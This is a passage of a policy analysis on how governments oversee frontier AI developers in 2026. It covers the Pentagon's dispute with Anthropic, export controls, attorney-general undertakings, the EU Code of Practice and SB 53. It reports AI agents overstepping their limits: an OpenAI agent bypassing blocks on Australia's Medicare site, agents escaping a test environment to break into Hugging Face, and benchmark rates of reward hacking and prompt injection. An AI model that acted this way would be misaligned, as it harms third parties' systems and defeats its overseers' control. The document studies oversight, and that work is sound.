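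### How long Australia waited

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent got round the blocks on the Medicare site and obtained unpublished statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

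Testing before release could not have prevented the breach of the Australian healthcare system. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access happened during internal training and evaluation. The model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI weeks or months earlier.

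In November, a minister gave the Australian parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show when each side learned of the breach. The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the site | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach | 54 |
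| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the site | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials heard | 92 |

For up to 54 of these days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach either. It found the breach by searching through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. It attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It sent its email to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia then took nine days to tell the top of its own government, so faster reporting by developers would not be enough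 without someone ready to act on the reports.

The delay also meant that an Australian minister discussed cooperation with OpenAI before his government knew that the company's agent had broken into a government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* describes how the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet Altman and other technology executives about working together on their most advanced models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach weeks before, though Altman may not have known about it.

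A delay of 83 days is long compared with the stages of the Accord. If an agent at one of the six signatories had broken into a government system on 3 December, the day the signatories agreed on their deadlines, and officials had learned of it 83 days later, they would have heard on 24 February 2027. By then both deadlines would have passed and the Super Intelligence Force would have finished its report.

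Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*, call the Medicare case the latest of several incidents that OpenAI disclosed well after they occurred. The Force warned about "delayed notification" after an Anthropic model had applied for visas, which suggests that American officials have the same complaint.

These delays probably understate the information gap, because they come only from incidents that a company found and disclosed. Australia's own systems had missed the break-in, so the government might never have known about it if OpenAI had said nothing. The government therefore had very little leverage over OpenAI's decision to report. OpenAI deserves some credit for looking and for telling the agency at all.

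This makes penalties hard to design. A government that punishes every incident a company reports gives companies a reason to search their logs less carefully, much as South Korea's decision on Naver rewarded vague technical reports. It would do better to punish late or missing reports more heavily than incidents, and to require companies to keep and search their logs. Australia's task force is considering whether OpenAI committed a crime, and the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. Some other jurisdictions already require reporting by law.

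### The state's ability to use what it gets

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's November 2026 story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. South Korea planned to spend three times as much renting GPUs for one team for six months. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

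CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and forced him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares to take the post. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now filling in. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at a frontier developer, so a government that distrusts everyone with that background will find it hard to hire people who can interpret test results.

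Soon after the June order, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the order. They also told it to take down the announcement of the three May agreements. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. A company that already has its models tested may gain if its rivals must have theirs tested too, and CAISI has no power to punish the company.

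In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

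Critics fear the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The change could also strengthen the ratchet effect, because it brings the testers closer to the officials who set targets. The White House negotiated the Accord's deadlines, so developers that describe their safeguards to CAISI in detail now have more reason to expect those details to come up in the next negotiation.

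### Evaluators outside and inside the companies

Private evaluators can fill some of the gap. One of them, Gray Swan (2026), launched a public tracker in December that compares frontier models on 17 safety benchmarks. It says it pays for these evaluations itself and fully controls what it publishes. In its tests for reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

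A government could use such results as a yardstick, and Google would have trouble arguing that nobody could do better. A single ranking would not be enough, however. Google's newer Gemini 4 models did best in tests of resistance to instructions that attackers hide in outside material. Attackers succeeded about 2 per cent of the time against them, compared with 94.3 per cent against the weakest model, Nvidia's. Gray Swan had developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia and published the result anyway, which is mildly reassuring about its independence. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

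Outsiders who test public models, like CAISI when it tests submitted ones, cannot learn how a company behaves internally without its records. ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No test of a finished model would have revealed this. But the Associated Press points out that developers can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. The auditors that the Accord requires will also depend on the companies that hire them.

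A government could instead place its own evaluators inside the companies, with the right to read incident logs and see every model in use. If each evaluator cost $400,000 a year, placing four in each of the six companies that signed the Accord would cost $9.6 million a year, which is almost all of CAISI's budget but only about an eighth of AISI's. Evaluators who spend years in a company may adopt its views or hope for a job there, so the government would need to rotate them and have them report to an agency that does not negotiate with the company.

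Even then, they would often know only what the company knows. In the Medicare case, an evaluator who could read the security team's records might have alerted Australia by 12 August, 29 days earlier than OpenAI did. In the 54 days before that date, an evaluator would have had to find the break-in among billions of runs that OpenAI had not yet searched.

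## When the US government used its power over developers

A government that has to ask for access to AI models can still harm their developers in other ways, as the US government did twice in 2026. In February it began excluding Anthropic from military work because the company refused a contract term, and in June it imposed controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models.

### What the Pentagon demanded

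American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The following year the Pentagon's AI office gave several frontier developers awards of up to $200 million each. Anthropic received its two-year award in July 2025.

Anthropic gave military users looser terms than ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. But the terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic could enforce these bans only through the contract. It could not see what military users asked Claude or alter a model once the Pentagon was running it.

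In the autumn of 2025, while discussing a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this demand general policy. He instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and Tillipman reports that they had 180 days to do it. He also told them to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications, a phrase that could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

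Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected to the company having a say in operations. He told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had said officials would have to call it in real time to get an exception to a ban. A commander would have good reason not to want to make such a call during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

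### The threat and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The second threat implied that Claude was essential, which conflicted with treating it as a risk.

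If the Pentagon had only ended the award, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million. The company told the court that the measures the government then took could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. It refused anyway, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts and fears, and one partner switched to a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

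The government needed no technical knowledge to do any of this. Anybody could see whether Anthropic had signed, so the chance of detection in the leverage formula was 100 per cent. The government was also trying to remove limits on a model, so the episode shows how much harm it can threaten, but not whether it can use such threats to make a model safer.

On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they did not reach one.

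### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. The courts disagreed about why the government had acted.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
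| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Effect | Blocks Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the first designation | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which Michael had written after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. If so, the threat was badly designed, because a company has reason to give in only if doing so will spare it.

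The second law Hegseth used was broader. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority counted this as manipulating the product, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the judges' worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

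Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She warned that a contractor whose lawful restrictions displeased the Pentagon would have to drop them or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that, under the majority's reading, even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay might qualify as a risk.

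The Pentagon needed only one valid designation, so Anthropic remains excluded from its work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

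The harm to Anthropic from the exclusion is hard to measure. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business. The appeals court was sceptical that its reputation had suffered, noting that Anthropic's reported value had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. The company's stock market debut in November valued it at far more. But Lin had already explained that a temporary order had blocked many of the measures since March, so Anthropic's growth does not show how much harm the full measures would have done.

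### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had made its own deal with the Pentagon. The two sides had negotiated for only a few days, and Altman later called the deal "rushed". According to Tillipman, the published extracts allow any lawful use and then refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, whereas OpenAI accepted limits on the same subjects but left the Pentagon to interpret them.

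Hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. By 2 March Altman had announced amendments. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the company's services.

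Tillipman doubts that the word "intentionally" leaves much of the ban intact. If analysts asked a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the map included 500 Americans, the analysts could say they had not set out to watch any of them. Still, OpenAI's staff and users got a written limit on surveillance within three days, while Anthropic had failed to keep a stronger one after months of talks. The Pentagon may therefore have cared more about who would interpret the limits than about avoiding them altogether.

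### Remedies in an "other transaction"

Anthropic's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype, which falls outside the main rules for federal contracts. NASA used the same kind of authority for its spacecraft agreements. OpenAI has not said which legal form its deal takes.

In an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes or end the contract when it likes. The contractor gets some protection in return, including a standard procedure for disputes under the Contract Disputes Act. The Act does not apply to other transaction agreements, so any right to end one early, take a dispute to a neutral person or claim compensation must be written into the agreement.

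If an agreement bans a use but does not say what happens after a breach, a developer with a valid complaint against an agency has no agreed way to pursue it. Such gaps can also hurt the state. If an agency pays a developer $20 million to reach a security target and the agreement has no repayment clause, the agency may struggle to recover the money when the developer misses the target. An ordinary contract would fill some of these gaps automatically.

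Claude reached classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military platform made by Palantir. When a model is supplied through another company in this way, the terms on how soldiers may use it may be in a commercial contract between that company and the developer, which the Pentagon did not sign.

### The case against regulation by contract

Tillipman calls the American approach to military AI "regulation by contract" and argues against it in five steps:

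1. The rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the government and individual companies instead of statutes or regulations.
2. A deal binds only those who sign it, and they can rewrite it without public debate, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did.
3. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government is often the only one to judge what is lawful when it uses the model.
4. The developer's remedies come too late. It can claim money or withdraw its technology, but by then the disputed use has already happened.
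5. Technical controls could prevent the use, but Hegseth's memo treats them as obstacles.

Tillipman concludes that contracts cannot substitute for public law on surveillance, autonomous weapons or intelligence, and that Congress and the courts should settle these questions.

The third and fourth steps are hard to dispute. The fifth depends on how the government runs the model. OpenAI says it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and keeps control of its own filters and monitoring, whereas Anthropic had no control after delivery. But Altman told staff only that he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", not that the Pentagon had to accept the filters.

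One argument for contracts is that they are faster than legislation. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached a deal in a few days and amended it within a few more, while Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI safety after years of attempts. Contracts are also flexible, because officials can write different terms for a chatbot and for a system that helps choose targets, and change them when the technology changes. They can do this with the powers and budgets they already have. For about two years, contracts also did some good by holding military users of Claude to two bans that went further than the law required.

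The Pentagon could reopen those bans because contracts are easy to change, which is the commitment problem in the theory of repeated agreements. A statute with the same bans would have been harder to change, though Congress might never have passed one.

Tillipman writes about contracts that limit what the government does. In a staged safety agreement, the developer makes most of the promises, so the state's power to interpret the text would strengthen the agreement. However, officials who lose interest in a target could still drop it in private.

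### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The government used a different power on 12 June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump's executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing ten days earlier. Export controls forbid companies from supplying certain technology abroad without a licence. Anthropic abruptly switched off both models, so customers in the United States lost access too.

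Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) traces the controls to a warning from Amazon about a "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. More generally, officials feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might misuse advanced models.

This time the Commerce Department had much more power over Anthropic than Anthropic had over it. Anthropic's main leverage was that officials wanted to use Mythos to find and repair flaws in software. On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. The controls had lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on them.

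The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, listing what Anthropic had agreed to do. The company would proactively detect and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work "diligently" with the government on standards and releases, including for future models.

These promises have only two of the six parts of a staged agreement, the parties and the obligations. They include no test score or date, no one to check the result, and no penalty, although the department could presumably reimpose the controls. Anthropic may have accepted more precise terms in private. If it did not, the government took the company's two best products off the market and settled for promises about as vague as those of 2023.

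### GPT-5.6 and licensing without law

On 26 June OpenAI was about to launch its new model, GPT-5.6, to the public. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Altman announced this as "bad news". He accepted the need for extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July *Axios* reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

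*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, argues that these events amount to licensing without a law. It reasons that the administration now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request worked like a requirement.

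The think tank mainly fears that officials could abuse their power. If the rules are secret and no court reviews the decisions, officials could delay one company's model to help a rival, or give one political party early access to a powerful tool before an election. The think tank cites no evidence that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and access to the courts.

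The administration replies that the system is voluntary, and the White House said in July that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's release. Altman called the process "very productive". Asad Ramzanali, a technology official under President Biden, told *Axios* that the new approach was right in the circumstances, but that the country should never have reached this point without rules.

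Lutnick undermined the official position when he wrote in a post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). For a few weeks, then, two leading developers needed something close to permission to launch their best models. But the arrangement lacked the features that make a licence useful to a regulator. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to show, how long officials have to answer and where a refused applicant can appeal. OpenAI got its answer after 12 days, but the public does not know what the company had to show.

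### How far the state depended on the developers

The Pentagon's need for Claude made its threats less convincing. Tillipman cites *Washington Post* reports that Claude, working through Maven, was proposing targets in the war with Iran. The newspaper also reported that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. The Pentagon was calling the company a threat to national security while relying on its model in a war. Anthropic did not try to exploit this dependence, and offered to help with the handover.

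Civilian officials also had reasons to soften the ban. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that two months after the designation, the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around it and use new Anthropic models. The court in California noted news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos.

The military's dependence on Claude may not have lasted long. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of coverage of a television interview, reports that Michael said in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities. If he is right, the Pentagon took no more than about nine months to replace a model it had used in combat. An agency that wants to remain able to punish a developer could shorten that time by running a second supplier's model alongside the first.

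Other suppliers were available. Altman told OpenAI staff that at least one other developer, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." A rival like that weakens the bargaining position of any developer that refuses a demand, unless the developer has something the rival cannot match, as Anthropic seemed to have with Mythos.

In principle, the state could use the same competition to get stricter safeguards, by offering a large contract to whichever developer accepts outside inspectors or keeps better logs. But if a developer agreed to keep its agents under control, the state would still have to check whether it did. This is less of a problem when a developer agrees to any lawful use, because signing the agreement already gives the Pentagon most of what it wants.

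### Why a large threat may buy little safety

In the earlier leverage formula, a developer that keeps its promises is safe from punishment. If officials may also punish a developer that has done nothing wrong, the formula becomes

leverage = cost of punishment × (chance of punishment after failing − chance of punishment after complying)

Suppose a developer would lose $500 million if it lost its best model for a few weeks, and better safeguards cost $60 million. Officials who can recognise good safeguards might act against a careless developer 30 per cent of the time and a careful one 2 per cent of the time. Leverage, the expected loss a developer avoids by being careful, is then 28 per cent of $500 million, or $140 million, so the safeguards are worth buying.

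If officials cannot tell the two apart very well and would act against the careful developer 25 per cent of the time, leverage falls to 5 per cent of $500 million, or $25 million. A developer that cares only about money would then skip the safeguards. Doubling the punishment to $1 billion raises leverage only to $50 million, which is still too little.

A developer in the second situation can reduce its risk more easily by staying on good terms with officials. It can brief them early, accept their requests and avoid criticising them in public. OpenAI did the first two in June, perhaps for good reasons of its own. *Axios* concluded that companies now need to "keep the government happy". The government benefits because it sees models earlier and can delay a launch, but a cooperative developer does not necessarily have good safeguards.

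Harsh punishment can discourage safeguards. Seventeen former national security officials, supporting Anthropic's request for a rehearing, told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). There is no evidence yet that developers have cut back on safeguards. But a developer that followed the February and June episodes could conclude that the government may punish it either for restricting a model or for not restricting one enough.

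One person familiar with the dispute told *Axios* that the June controls might have been unnecessary if the two sides had agreed beforehand how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. With a published scale, Anthropic could have tested Fable before launch and known which results would lead to controls. The Commerce Department could have set a score the company had to reach before the model went back on sale.

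## Agreements with law behind them

A law can set the standard and the penalty in advance, which the Commerce Department did not do before it imposed its June controls on Anthropic's models. The Accord's signatories accepted only that it might "make sense to codify" their promises one day, but other governments and two American states have already given developers' promises some legal force.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

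OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which can seek profit but has a stated public purpose. To do this, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that it had negotiated with OpenAI and "secured concessions" on safety and charitable assets.

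The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, contains the terms. Unlike Britain's memorandum with OpenAI, it is an undertaking to a law enforcer. Its main safety clauses work as follows:

- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider investors' profits.
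- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least one more director has to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Bonta's office also gets quarterly meetings with senior company staff, with "timely information" beforehand, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to certain changes, such as a change of control. The office can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. But no notice period covers a safety incident, and OpenAI does not have to pay for experts to examine one.

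Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the memorandum ends only if both agree. It sets no fine for a breach, so the state would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply, or argue that its own decision not to object rested on false information. Before the restructuring, Bonta could threaten to oppose the whole transaction. That threat was much weaker afterwards, because few judges would want to take apart a company that investors had already funded.

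Delaware's terms were similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, including the committee's chair, and advance notice of significant changes in governance. Weissman, a critic, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

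### The first year

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reports this testimony in its September review and calls it encouraging. A committee that can delay a product has more power than the Accord guarantees, though Kolter did not explain what the delays achieved.

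The same review found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time directors, so somebody has to tell them about a problem before they can use their power to stop it.

On 9 September 2026, less than two months before the deadline, OpenAI met the one dated requirement by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board only. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard, counts two nonprofit-only directors out of 11 and calls this "the bare minimum". That is fair, but the attorneys general had asked for no more. OpenAI met its target and did not exceed it, as the theory of rising targets predicts.

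The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. Not For Private Gain sets out the events before it. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test of its agents' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard of the earlier signs.

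It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its undertakings. The rule on considering only the mission binds directors, but employees seem to have made most of these decisions. Even for directors, a prosecutor would have to show what they were considering. The mission can also justify moving quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes an essay in which OpenAI's leaders argue that a future in which power is "broadly distributed" is safer. A director who believed this could approve an early release without considering profit.

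OpenAI has also not said publicly which matters count as "safety and security" and therefore need the committee's approval. The attorneys general obtained a strong power for the committee but left its scope to a contract between the nonprofit and the company it controls. California is entitled to a copy of that contract, so Bonta's office may know more than the public does.

### California's suit

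In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). California sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not for breach of the 2025 undertakings.

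The state's first claim is that OpenAI promised the public close monitoring and secure test environments while ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. Its second is that unsafe testing endangers everyone with a computer connected to the internet. The state can argue both without proving what any director was thinking, which may be one reason it chose them. It remained free to bring these claims under the memorandum, whose terms do not affect other litigation.

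The laws the state chose to sue under also carry penalties that the memorandum lacks. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order changing how OpenAI works.

Bonta's office has had trouble getting information despite its right to regular meetings. It served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with published material, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the state alleges that it did not provide the details of every incident.

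OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that the suit appears to single OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, but the suit does establish that Bonta still needed subpoenas despite his year-old agreement with OpenAI.

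### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union made the duties law first and then invited companies to help set out how to meet them. Its AI Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce "systemic" risks such as large-scale cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

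These duties are too general for an engineer to follow, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice with advice from companies, researchers and campaigners. The European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another adequate way.

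A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore loses a convenient way to comply but is still regulated. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it had to find its own way to meet the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any chapter, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still had to obey the Act.

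The law takes effect in stages:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must also comply |

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but its proposal did not change these three dates.

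The dates bring more models and more powers under the law, but they don't make the standard stricter. The Code raises the standard over time by committing signatories to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. As safeguards improve across the industry, a company that doesn't improve its own will fall short of its commitment. Like a yardstick, this standard measures developers against one another, so it misses dangers that they all neglect.

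The Commission could not fine anyone in the first year. It also said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. During that year, the Code was therefore closer to a pledge than its legal basis suggests. The Commission has now had its full powers for four months, which is a short time to investigate a company and hear its defence.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Article 93 also comes close to providing a legal form for staged agreements. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk while the Commission is considering such an order, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Unlike the companies that agreed on the Accord's dates, the provider negotiates knowing what will happen if the talks fail.

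### Which incidents a developer must report

Reporting duties could narrow the gap that the Medicare breach revealed, but their scope is open to dispute. The AI Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Stolen passwords and copied files, as at Hugging Face, do not fit easily into that list.

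The Code is more specific, giving signatories two days to send a first report about serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. These periods start when the company learns that its model was involved, so a slow search of its logs delays the report.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers a model that the company has not released. The Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses if they do not affect people's rights. A developer can therefore argue that an experimental model falls outside the law, but a regulator can reply that the Code covers risks throughout a model's development, and that an agent which breaks into another company is no longer an internal matter. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved models in training or testing, so how this dispute is resolved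 could determine whether the Commission learns of the next incident.

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer's monitors can also count if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably met neither condition. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia, but to California rather than the Australian government.

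### How SB 53 turns a company's policy into a legal duty

The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, would have imposed stricter duties on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The state senate then passed SB 53 37 to 0.

SB 53 lets developers set most of their own safety standards but requires them to follow those standards. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it measures catastrophic risks, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the dangers of using models internally. If it fails to follow the framework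 or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

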